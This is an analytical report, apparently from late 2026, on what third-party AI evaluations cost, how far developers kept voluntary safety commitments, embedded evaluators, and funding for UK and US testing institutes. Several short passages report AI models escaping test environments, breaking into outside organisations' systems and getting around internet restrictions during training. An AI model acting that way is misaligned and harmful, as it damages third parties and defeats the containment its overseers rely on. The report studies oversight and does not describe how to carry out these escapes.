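Even a trial of this size did not settle the question. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial was too small for the much lower rates they found. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 870 people, nearly six times as many, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from that low base. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the paper came out. Nobody could repeat a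 trial like this for every release, so testers will have to use cheaper tests most of the time and run trials only occasionally, to check whether those tests predict anything.

### What evaluators and auditors charge

The figures so far are mostly computing costs, and an evaluator would also charge for staff and overheads. No public price appears to exist for a complete third-party evaluation of a frontier model in 2025 or 2026.

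The same is true of full audits, which cover much more. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that auditors check a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. Their audit would include models the company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. They described four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings, so even a published price would mean little unless the reader knew the audit's level.

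Most of an audit's cost would be people's time. Five auditors working for three months at an assumed $4,000 a week each would cost about $260,000, not counting the time the developer's staff spend answering their questions. This is only a rough guess, and a deeper audit could cost several times as much.

Secure access also costs money, but it has no clear public price. METR has to set up access controls before it can test an unreleased model, and to test an open model it needs a computing provider that will not keep METR's private tasks. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks of giving outside evaluators access and on ways to reduce them. The cost will depend on the kind of access, because an evaluator who sends questions to a model over the internet needs far less protection than one who handles the model's weights, the numbers that make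 up the model.

### Ten separate tests or one shared test

Suppose ten institutes want to test the same model for the same risks. Each runs nine agent tests eight times, for about $35,600 in computing (the leaderboard's estimated $320,000 divided by nine models). Each also runs 68 hard tasks with a $300 limit per task, as in the Erdős benchmark, for $20,400, and buys one unpublished software flaw for $75,000, the middle of Canal's range.

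The other inputs are assumptions that each institute has three people working for two weeks at $4,000 a week and spends $20,000 on local-language or national-security tests.

In the shared version, one institute does the full test, and each of the other nine checks it by repeating a tenth of the runs and spending one person-week reviewing the records and methods. Coordination takes another four person-weeks.

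| Cost, in thousands of dollars | Ten separate tests | One shared test, nine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 560 | 106 |
| Unpublished software flaws | 750 | 75 |
| Testing and review staff | 240 | 60 |
| Coordination | 0 | 16 |
| Local-language and national security tests | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,750 | 457 |

Sharing saves about $1.3 million, or 74%. It saves nothing on the local tests, because Kenyan officials can learn little from a Korean-language test about how a model behaves in Swahili. Governments will also be reluctant to share tests that would reveal their concerns to others.

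The rest of the saving depends on whether the institutes trust one another. An institute that buys an unpublished flaw may refuse to pass it on, since sharing it makes a leak more likely. If each institute buys its own, the saving falls to 35%. If they share the flaw but the other nine insist on repeating the whole test, the saving is 38%. If each institute buys its own flaw and the other nine also repeat the test, the shared version costs slightly more than ten separate tests, because the institutes also pay for coordination.

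Some repetition is worth paying for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) noted that the right mix of outside assessments depends partly on a model's risks and the expertise available inside the company. Its report series distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider replicates the developer's work or reviews its methods, from robustness assessments, which use different methods. The nine checks in the example are a form of confirmation, except that they check another institute's work instead of a developer's.

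Confirmation would probably catch a mistake like the wrong prices in the Astra run, but it is less likely to catch a bad test. On the original version of one airline customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, and ten institutes repeating that test would have agreed on a misleading score. Different tasks can also change the result a lot. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR revised its test. In the example, a second full test with its own software flaw would raise the shared total to about $600,000, not counting the cost of writing new tasks. That still saves about two thirds, and it seems a better use of money than repeating the first test nine more times.

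Institutes already share some tools. UK AISI developed Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. METR has moved its main test to Inspect, and Epoch AI used the framework for the Erdős benchmark. Inspect is a public good in Olson and Zeckhauser's sense.

Sharing also reduces the burden on the developer, which the table leaves out. For ten separate tests, the developer has to set up accounts and security arrangements ten times, and its engineers have to answer ten sets of questions. Axios reported that testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with capped usage. If ten institutes run the same one-day test through that connection, it could take ten days for all of them to finish.

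### Cash, experts and delay

Large developers can afford these fees. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. One institute's full test in the example costs $175,000, less than 0.4% of the training cost. Ten separate tests would cost at most 3.5% of it, and a far smaller share of the largest developers' revenue and capital spending, which run to billions of dollars a year.

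Cost is a real obstacle for universities and small institutes. A single run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget, and a careful comparison of six models on PaperBench costs over $150,000. Grants or free computing would let these institutions do more testing.

Release delay is a much larger cost for developers. There seems to be no good public estimate of it. As an illustration, if a company with $20 billion in annual sales expects a new model to raise them by 5%, each week of delay postpones about $19 million in sales. Two weeks would postpone about $38 million, more than 20 times the cost of all ten tests. Some of those sales would just come later, but a rival could take the rest. As in the two-developer game, a donor who covers the evaluator's fee removes little of that loss. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

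Testing during training could reduce the delay. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for it because a dangerous model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. But earlier testing requires testing more versions of each model, which raises n in the formula, and containing them more securely, which raises F.

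Higher pay would ease the shortage of experts by attracting some from other work, but it takes years to train a virologist or a good security researcher. METR gives limited capacity as a reason for skipping some models, and its May list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seemed to result from testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. His explanation is more convincing for the first two, since the price of an unpublished software flaw used in a benchmark has little to do with goodwill. A donor could pay for the flaw, the computing and perhaps more staff. But if a developer allows only three days of access before release, a donor can't extend that period.

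## How far developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Large developers can afford outside tests, so their record on earlier promises gives some idea of whether cost is the obstacle. Several groups have scored that record, mostly using information the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments (15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

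Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the other 117 and reported that the commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of that gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices fitted the commitments better.

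Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The paper also gives this average as 23%, because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the text as one of the 11 companies at zero.

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same score as a company with no security. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have the best reason to withhold details of how they protect model weights, because those details could help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough about this to earn two of the three points, so other companies could probably say more than they do.

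Some scores are too generous. Companies earned 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got most of their points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% therefore measures documented steps, and actual compliance could be higher or lower.

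### Cheap and costly promises

If cost were the main obstacle to keeping commitments, companies should do well on indicators that are cheap to meet and badly on expensive ones. Wang and colleagues did not rate the indicators by cost, so the cost column below is a rough judgement.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point (of 16) | Likely cost | Another possible reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
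| Report what the model can do | 16 | Low | The report also advertises the model |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Low | Membership of one US government consortium was enough |
| Have outsiders red-team the model | 8 | Moderate | Some signatories do little model development |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments name | 2 | High | Experts on some of the risks are scarce |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1, or 2 with Palantir | High | Companies may keep such programmes secret |
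| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Low in cash | The company gives up some secrecy |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Low | The wording is vague |

The first five rows fit the cost explanation fairly well, but the last two don't. A large company could pay for public lectures on AI with a small part of its marketing budget, yet none of the 16 companies earned that point. Giving a government agency confidential information costs little, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that earned the point.

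Ability to pay doesn't explain the companies' ranking either. Apple, one of the world's richest companies, came last. Nvidia scored 50%, and neither Nvidia nor Meta scored any points for protecting model weights. Anthropic, which had far less money than any of these three, came second.

A better explanation is that companies kept the commitments that also served their business. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, while inviting strangers to report its flaws can be embarrassing. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding such reports, and eight scored zero, although several signatories were large software firms that could easily have paid a few bounties. This explanation also fits the early signatories' higher scores. If they were already doing much of what they promised, those scores overstate what the commitments changed, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Wang and colleagues wanted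 companies to report what they had done differently because of the commitments, but the commitments did not require this.

The companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. The wording of the commitments allowed both claims.

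### Who published a framework after Seoul

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, developers promise "sufficient resources" but no specific amount, so a developer with two safety staff and one with two hundred could both claim to have kept the promise. It is much easier to check whether each company published a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

At most ten of the 16 original signatories met that deadline. In March 2025, METR (2025) counted 12 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Two came from Magic and Nvidia, which had signed later. Among the original signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

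The number of companies with published frameworks then stopped rising. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve companies. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged in February 2025 that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, even though both had published documents. The group gave six companies an F and none higher than a B-, and it found all the risk thresholds vague.

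Lack of money is a poor explanation for the missing frameworks. Writing one takes some staff time, and Magic, a small start-up, wrote one. Carrying one out costs much more, so a company may be able to write a framework but unwilling to publish a promise it would then have to fund.

### What the frameworks promise

All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, either of which could force a developer to give up a product. Only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full ability during tests, the step that made the Erdős benchmark so expensive.

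*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve companies in much more detail, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

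These scores measure what companies' frameworks contain, not whether the companies follow them. Anthropic's 34% means that its framework contained about a third of what Stelling and colleagues looked for, weighted by importance. A company could score 8% and still do everything its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that their scoring involves judgement, and that low marks may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

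They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance (who takes decisions and who checks them), where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

Much of this would be cheap to fix. Appointing an executive risk officer costs one senior salary, but the median score for doing so was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. However, a risk officer with authority could delay a launch, which would cost far more than the salary. The frameworks don't show whether companies left the post out for that reason or had not thought of it.

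Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Some explicitly allowed exceptions for commercial reasons. Meta's early 2025 framework limited access to its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google's made some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. An outsider can't show that a company has broken such a promise without knowing what the company considers practicable, or how many rivals must adopt similar protections.

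### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company pledged to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception is consistent with the motive given in Semafor's headline.

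The argument for the change is serious. If one developer pauses and an equally capable rival carries on, the first loses customers and the public still gets the dangerous model. A pause by the leader does more good, because nobody else can immediately release something as powerful. But a developer with a big lead has the least to lose by pausing. The new condition therefore removes the pledge when a developer would lose the most by keeping it, as Downs and colleagues would predict for a deep promise with no penalty for breaking it.

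The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and its index partly reflects its own priorities. For instance, one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The finding about pauses, however, is based on changes in the companies' own texts, which anyone can compare.

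The Seoul commitments let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons. But signatories also promised to hold back models that are too risky, with no exception for cases where competitors go ahead. The new conditions are hard to reconcile with that promise, although each developer sets its own risk thresholds and could raise them instead.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from cybersecurity test environments and broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments. Although halting outside tests formally departs from a voluntary commitment, continuing them before fixing the containment would have been hard to defend, because they had already harmed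 outsiders. More money for evaluators would not have let the tests resume sooner unless it paid for better containment.

Developers did accept some expensive pauses in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in "Path to Astra" (September 2026). In September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, after internal safety tests.

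These pauses count against the simplest version of the two-developer example, in which a developer never delays while a rival carries on. OpenAI held back a model even though Anthropic released two new ones in September. The pauses are weaker evidence that voluntary promises work. OpenAI paused after its systems had attacked another company. It had obvious reasons to fear lawsuits and lost customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the industry. A written pledge may have made the decision easier, but a company with no pledge might well have done the same.

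The developers' more recent support for pausing is also conditional. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute noted that they would do so only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. Neither company offered to go first, and the situation they described was an assurance game, as in the earlier example.

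### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with roughly the access an employee has. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and ask staff why they made a decision, which a tester with a few days' access can't do.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that would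 disqualify Accenture.

Anthropic's second arrangement looks more independent. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, so it is unclear where Accenture fits.

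METR probably pays its own staff for this work. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Self-funding protects METR's independence, but it also makes the amount of scrutiny depend on how much donors will give.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

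Anthropic can probably afford the salaries. At the $4,000 a week assumed earlier for testing staff, six people cost about $1.25 million a year. Anthropic's planned safety spending averages at least $200 million a year, so even a team of 100, at about $21 million, would take up roughly a tenth of it. The difficulty is who should pay, because evaluators who take Anthropic's money depend on the company they are judging, and would otherwise have to raise the money elsewhere.

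OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which the AI newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described as good choices on terms that fall short of Altman's promise. The four have different tasks:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
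- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). This is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second assessment depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

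Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an evaluator's freedom to publish depends on details. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company keep an embarrassing account of a meeting out of a report if no document supports it.

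None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. They also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet standardised this kind of assessment and that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. That could justify starting with a pilot, but OpenAI has not yet delivered the employee-like access that Altman pledged.

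OpenAI's treatment of its own staff may matter as much as the contracts. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees believe Balesni and Korbak, they are likely to tell an embedded evaluator less.

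### The White House accord

The newest promise, a voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, covers more companies. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

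Because of the word "or", a company could avoid a full audit by hiring an evaluator that only tests its models. In October, CNBC reported that nobody had settled how to fund the outside reviewers, how much they would see, or whom they would report to.

| Promise | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic has appointed Accenture |
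| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably METR, from its own funds | Six researchers have access |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreements signed on 16 November |
| External auditor under the accord | Apparently each company | Unsettled | OpenAI counts its four agreements towards this |

OpenAI's claim to have met the accord this way is plausible, as thezvi concedes, because the accord requires less than Altman asked for. No similar step by Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceXAI seems to have become public. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both paid outside testers before, and the Future of Life Institute treats such payment as a limit on the testers' independence.

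In every row of the table, the company being evaluated chooses its evaluator. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model. He is right that evaluators need money, since most are small non-profits. But grants would not change OpenAI's agreements with METR and Transluce, which limit the scope of METR's work and prevent Transluce from publishing results about internal models.

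### The argument over voluntary measures

One advantage of voluntary measures is speed. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's essay, before any law required it. Developers can also try different arrangements and see which works, which is useful while the science is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to predict from a test what a model will do in other settings. A law that specified today's tests in detail could require companies to keep running bad ones.

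One company's promise can also put pressure on others. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within a day, and six companies signed a weaker version within three weeks. On frameworks, Stelling and colleagues argue that once one developer adopts a practice, its competitors find it harder to claim that the practice is impossible. Developers also have their own reasons to want oversight. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Global Security Mag that models going rogue is a business risk for the companies that make them.

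Critics reply that a developer can withdraw a voluntary measure as quickly as it introduced it. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge after about two and a half years, before it had to use the pledge in a close race. CNBC quotes critics who compare the present arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

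The critics are more convincing about promises that demand a lot from developers. The developers' case is strongest for new practices that require little of them, such as giving six outsiders laptops and desks, and METR's access may be very valuable. But because these arrangements are voluntary, Anthropic could give outsiders access in October, OpenAI could offer narrower terms in November, and either company could end its arrangement next year without breaking the law.

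Some of the critics' demands would not need a law. Wang and colleagues want commitments that define a goal, specify what evidence would show that a company has met it, and fit the company's business. They also suggest that, six months after signing, each signatory publish a report on what it did to keep each promise. Reports on the White House accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

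## How governments fund their AI testing institutes

Developers have chosen most of the outside evaluators given access to their models so far, and have paid some of them. A government testing institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' money to pay its staff, but it depends on legislators to keep funding it and on ministers to let it publish. The British and American institutes are useful to compare because they test some of the same models on very different budgets.

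The American institute has changed its name twice but remained a unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its emphasis away from safety, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

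### Two budgets side by side

An opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint describes UK AISI as the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, with about £66 million a year compared with $10 million for the US centre. At $1.33 to the pound, the UK figure is about $88 million, nearly nine times the US one.

Other comparisons give a smaller gap. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the British institute almost six times as much as the US centre, a lower ratio because it includes a loan. The US centre receives $10 million from Congress and is borrowing another $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal government technology. This brings its total for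 this year to about $15 million. All three comparisons fit a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

| | UK AISI | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million ($88 million) | Up to $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | Exact number unknown, but more than three times the American number | Exact number unknown |
| Legal position | No direct regulatory powers | No law sets out its duties, and nobody has to follow its advice |
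| Length of funding | £240 million in 2025 and £120 million more in October 2026, periods unknown | One year at a time, apart from the loan |
| Published results | Findings appear in developers' own safety reports | Model assessments until June 2026, none since |

Determining whether Britain or the United States is the exception would require comparable figures for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France, Australia, Kenya and India. If Mint's ranking is right, they all spend less than about £66 million a year on testing, but a ranking doesn't show how much less.

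The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, or a little under twice as much money per employee. It could spend the difference on computing, outside research or better pay.

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of public goods predicts that the biggest state will pay more than its share, but Britain spends far more on its institute than the United States, whose economy is several times larger. The theory can explain this if Britain gets benefits that other countries don't share. Britain has few frontier developers, and a respected institute gives its officials an early look at foreign companies' models. The US government has other ways to influence companies at home, as it showed in 2026 when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

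### What the British sums cover

The £240 million and the £66 million a year probably overlap, so adding them together may count the same money twice. The £240 million looks like a budget for several years, since it would last about three years and eight months at £66 million a year.

The third sum is an additional £120 million for the institute. The British government announced it on 24 October 2026, four days before its annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that the money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. Neither article gives the period it covers, although EconoTimes gives one for a much smaller item in the same package, £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute.

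The effect of the £120 million on the institute's annual budget depends heavily on the period it covers. If the institute gets it all in one year on top of £66 million, its budget for that year nearly triples, to £186 million. Spread evenly over three years, the money would bring the annual budget to £106 million, and over five years to £90 million, a rise of about a third. A one-year payment would also be hard to spend well, because the institute would have to find scores of specialists at once and might not be able to keep them when the money ran out.

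The £120 million is a pledge until the institute receives it. It is about a fifth of the £621 million in AI measures that EconoTimes added up from the announcement. The government did not present that total. The other security items are £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £165 million for biosecurity.

### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

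The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will also contribute, but not in cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

A model credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's models, so the laboratory can't use it to hire a virologist or buy a freezer. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory had planned to spend £30 million of its own money on running models. The credits would free that £30 million for salaries and equipment. The other £170 million in credits would pay for model use that the laboratory hadn't thought worth buying, so it would value them at less than £170 million. The gift may also cost the companies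 less than its face value, because the price normally includes a profit margin.

Access to less restricted models could be worth more than the credits. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens may need answers that public models refuse to give, and governments cannot buy that access if developers won't provide it.

Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, counted at face value, could supply two thirds of the laboratory's £300 million. Both companies also build models that UK AISI tests. The credits go to the laboratory, so neither company is funding the institute that tests its models, but the same government runs both bodies. Officials who hope to renew the credits have a reason to be lenient with the two companies, and scientists who have built years of work around a company's models are badly placed to judge whether those models make a biological attack easier.

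There is a reasonable case for accepting the gift. Developers already give testers free access, and few people would want taxpayers to pay OpenAI's full price to test OpenAI's model. The laboratory will probably do more useful work with the credits than without them. Having two rival donors also helps, since the laboratory could continue if one left.

A company that decides every year whether to renew its credits can retaliate for a bad test result by withdrawing them, and that threat exists even if nobody mentions it. A contract that fixes the amount for several years prevents such retaliation. The government could reduce the risk further by publishing the terms and keeping enough cash in the laboratory's budget to buy other companies' models.

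### Permission to spend and money to spend

The US Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, a law that permits the programme and often sets the most that Congress intends to spend on it. It then passes an appropriation, a law that provides the money. If Congress authorises $100 million for an agency but appropriates $10 million, the agency can spend only $10 million.

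Congress has funded the US centre although no law specifically authorises it or sets out its duties. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported that the fiscal 2026 deal gave $55 million for AI research at the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including the centre's share. The lawmakers' explanatory statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than" $55 million for the wider research and "up to" $10 million for the centre, so NIST could have given the centre less than $10 million under the deal.

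The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in the House of Representatives, would authorise $100 million for the centre in each of the fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029. The centre could keep unspent money for later years, which would help with long projects. But the part of the act that creates the centre would expire three years after becoming law.

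The draft would also give the centre far more to do, so ten times the money would not pay for ten times as much testing. The draft lists 27 duties, including testing foreign models, drawing up a list of occupations that need AI training, and licensing and supervising the organisations that audit developers.

Congress can authorise the centre without funding it, but one clause would partly get around this by letting the centre charge fees to licensed auditors and to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The centre could charge up to the cost of its work and spend the proceeds without waiting for an appropriation. Developers would then be paying for the centre that tests them, as OpenAI and Anthropic will for the British laboratory. Unlike the laboratory, the centre would set its fees by a public rule, so a company couldn't stop paying because it disliked a finding.

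The only version that a committee has approved would authorise much less money. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a separate Obernolte bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is $120 million over six years, compared with $300 million over three in the draft. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment.

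Opposition to the money doesn't seem to have been the reason. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said at the same session that she would have supported the amendment. Transformer reported that a procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million. Obernolte also conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. That is a fair reason to wait, but an odd one for the bill's sponsor to give, since his draft had already named a sum.

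The rest of the package has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that House Republicans still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and repeated the figure of $100 million a year. A combined bill could restore that figure, but the committee's text has $20 million.

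If the bills don't pass by then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recorded that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. This may not hurt the centre's chances, because Trahan and Lofgren are Democrats, and Transformer reported that most Democrats' objection to the draft was to its override of state AI laws. A bill that funded the centre and left state laws alone might do better in the new Congress than in the old one.

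None of these bills provides any money. Funding depends on the annual spending bills, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text for the Commerce Department on 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre. The centre's 2026 share appeared in the explanatory statement, so any figure for 2027 is likely to be in the Senate's equivalent.

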